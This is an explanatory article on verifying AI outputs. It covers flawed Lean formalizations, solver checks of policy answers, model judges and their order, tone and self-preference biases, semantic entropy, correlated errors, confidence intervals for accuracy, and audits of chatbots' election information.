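Cryptographers had to estimate separately how much computation the attack would need at those sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two US standards with this attack. The group still expects the attack to improve, and a Lean proof of the theorem does not rule out a better one.

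### A provable statement that is too weak

*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, states that "a Lean certificate says that a conclusion follows from the assumptions". Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended.

Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 = 3 + 7. Suppose that a model translates it into Lean like this:

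```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n = p + q :=
  ⟨2, n - 2, Nat.prime_two, by omega⟩
```

The second line means "there are natural numbers p and q such that p is prime and n = p + q". The model left out the condition that q is also prime. The last line, which is the whole proof, takes p = 2 and q = n − 2, so for 10 it gives 2 + 8, although 8 is not prime. Lean accepts the proof because the statement is true, and the name "goldbach" has no effect on the check.

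One clue is that the proof never uses the assumption that n is even. The correct statement also needs the condition `q.Prime`, and this proof would fail with that condition added.

Mistakes that make a statement false are easier to notice. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero. Since 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, this version is false, and nobody can prove it unless the kernel has a bug. Anthropic's version correctly requires all three numbers to be positive, as Asher (2026) shows in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*. Asher also found that some intermediate results in Anthropic's proof are narrower than the versions in the source papers. That doesn't weaken the final theorem, but a mathematician can't assume that Lean has checked the original versions.

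Simple automatic checks catch only some weak statements. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes faulty files that compiled, meaning Lean reported no errors. One was empty. Another defined the mathematical concept it was meant to formalize as "true". A third had a correct definition but no theorem, and another contained only half of the theorem. Each time the researchers added a check for one fault, a file with a different fault passed.

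Meek and colleagues found subtler examples when they had AI agents formalize a textbook on numerical analysis. The agents completed proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements. One theorem covers matrices of any size, but the Lean version proved only the cases from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7. Other Lean statements added assumptions that the book didn't make, or covered only one part of a multi-part definition.

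A formalization can also be correct but prove something other than a paper's main result. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 papers. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture.

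### How often formal statements are wrong

Researchers have measured faulty formalization in several ways. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports human judgments of whether 59 formalizations matched the original statements. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, and experts judged its translations.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) automatically tests formal statements of problems that have a single right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. For example, if a problem asks for the smallest number with some property and the model leaves "smallest" out of the formal statement, several answers may be provable.

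| Study | What it examined | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Compilation* | 59 formalizations | 12 (20%) |
| *LeanSide* | 1,038 correct proof steps | 18 (2%) |
| *LeanSide* | 117 incorrect proof steps | 22 (19%) |
| *Efficient Proof Generation* | problems formalized by GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8% flagged |

The *Beyond Compilation* figure includes six formalizations that didn't compile, which Lean would have rejected. Of the 53 that compiled, six (11%) were faulty. The human judges also missed at least one error. A later check found that a statement they had approved assumed that a series converges in any order, which the original did not. The Lean version therefore excludes series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ⋯, whose sum depends on the order of its terms.

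In *LeanSide*, students' incorrect steps were much more likely than correct ones to be mistranslated into Lean. When the translation of an incorrect step didn't compile, the software revised it until it did, which sometimes corrected the student's mistake. Lean could then accept the student's incorrect step. Models that split answers into atomic claims can cause the same problem by correcting an error before it is checked.

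The 1.8% is a minimum, because the two-answer test misses any faulty statement that still has only one provable answer. The test caught errors that model judges missed. Across several experiments it flagged 225 statements, including 17 that two model judges had both rated as faithful. When the researchers told the judges that two answers were provable, both changed all 17 verdicts.

An expert can read a short statement in a few minutes, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of finite symmetry), which the company Axiom has formalized. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones carefully.

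According to Xena, the proof itself is the strongest evidence that this statement is right. If a definition left a group off the list, the theorem would probably be false and so impossible to prove. But this argument works only for mistakes that make a statement false. If a definition were too broad, the theorem could become easier to prove, as the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture did.

### Checking answers against a company's rules

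The same approach can work for business rules, which are often simpler than mathematics. A logic solver is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Suppose a company gives parental leave to employees who have worked there for at least 12 months, but not to contractors. Somebody asks its chatbot, "I've worked here for 14 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers yes.

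1. Before the chatbot goes into use, a person or a model translates the policy into a rule: *eligible* if and only if *employee* and *months ≥ 12*.
2. A model translates the question and answer into conditions: *months = 14* and *eligible*.
3. The solver looks for a case that fits the rule and the question but makes the answer false. It finds one, a contractor who has worked there for 14 months.
4. The software withholds the answer, and the chatbot asks whether the person is an employee. If so, no such case remains and the answer is approved.

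The solver's verdict is repeatable, and the contractor example shows a reviewer what was missing. But both translations can go wrong. If the rule contains *months > 12* instead of *months ≥ 12*, the solver will approve an answer that wrongly refuses an employee who has worked there for exactly 12 months. Policies also contain words such as "reasonable" and "exceptional", which somebody has to interpret before a solver can use them.

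A vendor's accuracy figure for such a product is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which steps it covers. If testers write the rules and conditions by hand, the solver should be right nearly every time, but that result wouldn't measure how often a model mistranslates an employee's question. The error rates for Lean statements are independent evidence that translation into logic can fail, but they come from mathematics and can't be used to predict the rate for a leave policy.

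A company can measure its own error rate by running the whole system on, say, 200 past questions that its personnel department has already answered, including cases at the 12-month limit. It should count wrong approvals separately from wrong rejections, because a wrong rejection sends a correct answer to a person for review, while a wrong approval gives an employee false information marked as checked.

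## Using one model to check another

A solver can check an answer about parental leave because somebody has turned the policy into a rule. Summaries, essays and medical advice usually have no such rule, and people can't read thousands of answers a day. Developers therefore often have a language model, called a model judge, grade the answers.

A second model is only partly independent of the first, since it may have learned the same mistakes from the same web pages. Anyone who relies on a second model as a check has to measure how many errors it catches.

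### Ways to get a verdict from a model

- *Grading against a rubric.* The judge reads one answer and scores it against written criteria, such as "warns about taking apixaban with diclofenac".
- *Comparing two answers.* The judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. Both may still be wrong.
- *Measuring agreement.* Software asks a model the same question many times and counts how often the answers match.
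- *Reading confidence.* The user asks the model how sure it is, or software reads the probability of the token "True" when the model has to label its own answer true or false. With access to the model's hidden states, researchers can also train a probe, a small program that predicts from those numbers whether an answer is right.

### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is harder than it sounds, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first. Their simplest version needs only the texts:

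1. Ask the model the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Have a language model decide which answers mean the same thing. Two answers do if each implies the other.
3. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
4. Calculate each group's share p of the answers, and then the entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose that seven of the ten answers put Feynman's birth in Queens, two in Manhattan and one in Boston. Then

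H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

H would be 0 if all ten answers meant Queens and about 2.30 if they named ten different places. A developer can set a threshold for H above which the system declines to answer or searches for documents.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on questions about trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences and arithmetic. Its AUC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Entropy based on exact wording averaged 0.69, and the model's own probability of "True" averaged 0.70.

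The grouping can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1 October 1998" in some runs and "1998" in others. The year doesn't imply the day, so the software put these answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. "Queens" and "New York City" would cause the same problem.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from run to run. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then 0.

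A model can often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computer science course put each question to models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate. These are older models and unusually hard questions, so the 48% figure is a poor guide to everyday use today, but the results show that 80% agreement doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

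Ding also compared agreement with stated confidence and the probability of "True" on 50 questions, and none was clearly the best guide to correctness.

Some later work has reduced the computation such methods need. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from hidden states. The method in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the token probabilities of a single answer, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need many answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that small changes to a model can shift these probabilities considerably.

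### Validating a judge by hand

Before relying on a judge, its users can compare it with people on a sample of answers. The people should label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they label 250 answers, with these results:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find it wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People find it right | 10 | 190 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, here 40 / 50 = 80%. *Specificity* is the share of right answers that it passes, here 190 / 200 = 95%.

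The judge and the people agree on 230 of the 250 answers, or 92%. That sounds impressive, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge and the people each mark 20% of the answers as wrong, so they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the answers by chance. They actually agree on 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

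Now suppose the judge reads 1,000 new answers and flags 12% of them. The flags include some right answers and miss some wrong ones, so 12% is not the error rate. The corrected rate is

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

That means about 93 answers were wrong, and the judge flagged 75 of them. Its other 45 flags, more than a third of the total, were false alarms.

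*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the hand-labelled sample. In this example, the 95% interval is about 4% to 14%. Having the judge read 100,000 answers would narrow it only to about 5% to 13%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 250 labels.

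Uncorrected scores also make systems look more alike than they are. With this judge, true error rates of 10% and 30% would appear as 12.5% and 27.5%.

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new answers. If a new chatbot makes subtler mistakes than the one in the sample, the judge may miss more of them, which would make the corrected rate too low. The corrected rate also becomes unstable when the judge is little better than guessing, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55%, the divisor is only 0.15, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by nearly seven points.

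### Order, tone and repeated runs

A model judging two answers should pick the same one whichever comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most stable of four judges and 53% for the least stable. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes, and the order of the parties and their arguments determined the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

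Newer models can be much less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. After they subtracted the verdicts that changed when they resent the same request, swapping the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts, compared with 37% and 21% for two older judges.

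Users can find these unstable verdicts by asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges' verdicts matched the reference in 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order did not change the verdict, but in only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. It is sensible to count a verdict that changes as a tie or send it to a person.

Tone is harder to control for. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical "typed decision model" fell from 99% to 42%. This new kind of judge returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Tone also affected the ordinary 2026 judges. Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, since an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

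Verdicts also vary when the same judge repeats a comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Verdicts on most pairs were fairly stable, but for one pair 56% differed. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so order effects may explain part of this variation. In a study by Lukassen and colleagues (2026), judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on everyday questions.

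Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of a judge model reduces chance variation in the verdict. In Yagubyan's test, 11 runs were enough on average to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. But if the judge usually picks the wrong answer, more runs make a wrong majority more likely.

### Judging answers from the same model

Models used as judges also tend to favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models showed this bias, and telling them which model wrote each answer slightly reduced it.

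The cause of this self-preference is disputed. A model that has wrongly learned that Feynman was born in Queens will write that and then approve it, without recognising the answer as its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by comparing how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge's difficulty with the question accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, most of them with older models, but some preference remained.

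Writing style may also contribute to a model's preference for its own output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models judge choices of story constraints, which carry no writing style. The models showed no preference for their own choices when the choices weren't labelled by source. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

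Whatever the cause, a model used as a judge may accept a wrong answer that the same model wrote. Using a different model as the judge and hiding which model wrote the answer should help, but different models also make many of the same mistakes.

### Why two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of false claims. If their misses are independent, both miss the same claim 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. In general, the rate is

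p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.3, both checkers miss 3.7% of false claims, nearly four times as many as with independent misses. With a correlation of 1, they miss 10%, so the second checker adds nothing.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and take a majority vote, in the hope that separate teams will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of those inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Programmers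 working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their training data overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on judging whether claims were true. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25.

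The researchers also used probes to read the models' hidden states. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that percentage rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy usually matters more than whether the two come from different companies.

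Testers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models separately judge the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Like other metamorphic tests, this one misses consistent errors, such as both models accepting only the false claim.

Larger panels don't solve the problem either. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

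9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

When all nine models on the panel agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Some of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, so people disagreed about them too.

A test on legal questions with definite answers had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote often picked it.

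*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. These models make fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining ones are harder for another model to catch.

### Judging research proposals

Models do much worse as judges when experts find it hard to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

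Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. The final test keeps 92 pairs with a clear difference in score, and the team estimates human agreement on these pairs at 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

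Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On pairs written for different questions, where this mattered less, Fable 5 reached 69%.

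The labels record experts' preferences, not which research would have succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The researchers and Fable might both do better with more time and better tools.

### Which tasks suit a model judge

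The strongest argument for model judges is their low cost. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 comparisons cost between $0.31 and $7.28 with the 2026 language models, and at most $0.20 with typed decision models. Having people check a single biography for FActScore cost about $4. A company can therefore have a model read every answer its chatbot gives, rather than only the small sample that people could read.

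Accuracy depends heavily on the task. The same 2026 language models chose the better answer in 94% to 98% of pairs where one answer had been written to be clearer. On everyday questions, they matched the reference in only 72% to 80% of pairs, though some of the references were doubtful.

Rubric grading works best for narrow questions when the judge is given the evidence, such as whether a passage supports a claim or whether an answer contains a required warning. The judge then depends less on its own knowledge, though it can still misread the evidence, as the judge in *LLMpedia* sometimes did. Comparisons are useful for choosing between two versions of a chatbot over thousands of questions, if the judge is given each pair of answers in both orders. Semantic entropy is useful for short factual questions without a reference answer, where it can help people decide which answers to look up first.

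Model judges are a poor choice for checking whether a citation exists, because ordinary software does this more reliably. They are also weak at catching popular misconceptions, which several models may share, and at assessing research ideas that experts can barely agree on.

Even a good judge is better at finding answers that need review than at clearing answers for use. Suppose a hospital uses the judge from the worked example on 1,000 answers about drugs. A pharmacist who reviews the 120 flagged answers will find about 75 errors. About 2% of the 880 answers that the judge passed will still be wrong, and its verdicts don't show which ones.

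## Estimating how often a system is right

A pharmacist can correct a chatbot's flagged answers one at a time, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the chatbot needs to know how often the answers are wrong. Testers estimate this rate by grading the chatbot's answers to many questions.

### From questions to a rate

1. *Define the questions and the errors.* "Questions our nurses ask about doses" is a usable range, while "medical questions" is too vague. The testers also have to decide whether an incomplete answer or a refusal counts as an error.
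2. *Draw a random sample.* Logs of real questions are the best source. Testers who write their own may leave out the badly worded ones that people actually type.
3. *Run each question several times*, in the product that people will use.
4. *Grade the answers* against a key that somebody prepared before seeing them. If a model does the grading, correct the rate for the judge's own mistakes.
5. *Report the rate with its uncertainty*, along with the date and the version tested.

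If a system gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error measures how much that share would typically vary from one sample to another:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a chatbot gets 360 of 400 questions right, so the proportion correct, p, is 0.9. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the estimate is 90%, give or take 3 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

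Many published comparisons use far fewer than 400. The sizes below are for benchmarks (standard test sets) listed in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | 95% margin for a model that gets 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | ±11 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (computer tasks) | 66 | ±7 points |
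| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | ±4 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | ±2 points |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 12,000 | ±0.5 points |

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the simple formula for large samples, but the formula is unreliable for the smallest tests. For 18 right answers out of 20, it gives an impossible range of 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, gives 70% to 97%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend such alternatives in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025).

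Related questions also widen the margin. Suppose the 400 questions are really five questions about each of 80 drugs. A model that knows little about a drug will probably get several of its five questions wrong. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the test is worth only

400 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 133 independent questions

and the margin grows from 3 points to 5. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends allowing for such groups, and reports that doing so can more than triple the standard error on popular tests.

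Miller also recommends comparing two systems question by question, because some questions are hard for both. In the earlier example of 200 birthplaces, a new version of a model corrected 14 wrong answers and introduced 10 errors. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(14 + 10) / 200, or 2.4 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +7 points, so the new version may be worse.

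### Average accuracy and consistency

Two systems that are both right 90% of the time can behave very differently. One might have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. If its runs are independent, its chance of answering a given question correctly eight times in a row is only 0.9^8, or about 43%. Another might always answer the same 90% of questions correctly and always get the rest wrong.

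| How the system reaches 90% | Right in all 8 runs | Margin on 400 questions, 1 run each | Margin on 400 questions, 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every question | 43% | ±2.9 points | ±1.3 points |
| Half the questions always right, the other half right 80% of the time | 58% | ±2.9 points | ±1.6 points |
| Nine-tenths always right, one-tenth always wrong | 90% | ±2.9 points | ±2.9 points |

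Testers can distinguish a system whose answers vary between runs from one whose answers never change only by repeating questions. Repetition also narrows the margin of error, but only by averaging out the variation between runs. If a system never changes its answers, asking it 400 questions five times each provides no more information than asking them once.

Which system is more useful depends on the task. If a program can check each answer, as Lean checks proofs, a system with some chance of solving every problem is better, because it can keep trying until an answer passes. For drug questions, a hospital may prefer the system that always fails on the same tenth of questions, since staff can find those questions and warn people not to ask them.

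Consistency matters even more for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. If a task has eight steps and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the agent completes the task 43% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes.

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced a test of repeated success for agents that deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on an average attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that second figure would have been only about 2%, so some tasks must have been much easier for the model than others.

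Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured reliability more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested how consistent 14 models were between runs, how well they tolerated small changes to a task, how well they predicted their own failures, and how harmful those failures were. Recent models were much more capable than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the results may not describe current agents.

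A system may also get a fact right under one wording and omit it under another. In 2026, mail ballots in Utah had a field for four digits from an identity document, but officials could count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. When researchers asked six models about this rule directly, in English and Spanish, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 9 of the models' 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check.

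### When a test finds no errors

A test without a single error doesn't establish an error rate of zero. If each independent trial has a probability p of an error, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

A tester who finds no errors in 300 trials can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/300, or 1% (the "rule of three").

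States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on common questions about voting, such as how to register. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no factual errors in 402 responses.

The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.75% on the error rate for 402 independent responses, but these weren't independent, because the researchers asked the systems the same few questions repeatedly. At least 79 of the responses also couldn't state a wrong deadline, because they contained no answer. Google had begun to respond to election questions with only lists of links. The fall in the error rate from 7% or 8% is too large to be chance, though the second round covered three states instead of six.

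The rule of three requires enormous tests when errors are rare but serious. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked out the consequences for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Life-critical aircraft software is typically required to have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer. With 1,000 computers in parallel, the test would still take about 342 years.

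Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix faults, but this too requires too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. The other was to run several independently written programs and assume that they rarely fail together. Testing that assumption would take just as long, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program had already given reasons to doubt it.

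Their argument applies whether or not the software is deterministic. A deterministic program fails on the same inputs every time, but testers don't know which inputs will arrive in flight, so they must still treat failures as random. Programmers can supplement testing with a proof, as CompCert's developers did, but that option is rarely available for a chatbot. To support a claim that fewer than one in a million of its answers about drugs are dangerous, a company would need to check about 3 million independent answers and find none dangerous. At ten minutes per answer, this would take one person about 250 working years.

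### Knowing an answer and being willing to guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or decline, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a wrong guess from a refusal. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall in areas such as law, health and business, measures both:

- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

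Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so refusals cost nothing. Take two imaginary models, each given 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 300 | 30 |
| Not attempted | 100 | 570 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 5% |
| Net score | 30 | 37 |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but Model B gives a tenth as many wrong answers. Only 30% of Model A's responses are wrong. The 75% is how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one.

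The latest results from Artificial Analysis show the same separation between accuracy and hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declined most of the questions, comes next at 8%.

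A model can therefore have a high hallucination rate but make few errors, or have a low rate but know little. A hospital might prefer a model that often declines to answer, because a nurse can look up the dose elsewhere. In a quiz, a wrong guess does no harm. In either case, the buyer needs to know the number of wrong answers as well as the hallucination rate.

### Why audits of voter information disagree

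Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested what chatbots told voters. Their published error rates range from 0% to 36%.

In one of the more detailed audits, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, tested six models on 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). Fifteen of the questions for each state were ordinary ones about voting, and five were leading questions based on disputed claims. The researchers compiled complete answers to the ordinary questions from official sources before grading.

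Another group, Innovating for the Public Good, took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI services. The project had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The 13.9% error rate that NPR reported in November comes from an October sample of answers about voting rules and procedures.

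*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that most answers about when, where and how to vote were about 92% to 95% accurate. A study by the company Forum AI found far more errors in answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

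| Audit | Date | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January and February 2026 | factual errors | 0% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | published May 2026 | at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| The same answers | June 2026 | outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
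| The same sample | October 2026 | could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Greene, in Bode and Groome | published November 2026 | inaccurate | about 5% to 8% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what counts as an error. Suppose a voter without identification asks what to do, and the answer omits the option of a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming that the voter is eligible. This answer would be incomplete by ISD's standards, but under States United's rules it would contain no error if everything it stated was true. In the States United study, 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out candidates, but these omissions did not affect the 0%.

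The measured error rate also depends on which questions are asked. The ISD team chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and warns that its results don't estimate performance nationwide. Even among its ten states, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio. Forum AI's study covered news topics more widely, so its election questions may have involved more than voting procedures.

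A combined rate also depends on which services the testers include and how many answers each one contributes. In the October sample, Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. A voter who used only ChatGPT would therefore have encountered a lower error rate than the combined 13.9%. GPT-5.5 also did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the ISD results, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 64%. Because two separate audits found this gap, it is better established than any of the overall rates.

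The smaller differences between models in the ISD results mean little. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English once, so Sonnet's 64% has a margin of error of about 8 points and is effectively the same as Grok's 66%. The six models' 900 answers also give less information than 900 independent answers would, because the models share errors. For example, every model gave an outdated answer in at least one language to a question about mail ballots in Pennsylvania, stating that officials could reject a ballot merely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A 2025 court ruling had forbidden this.

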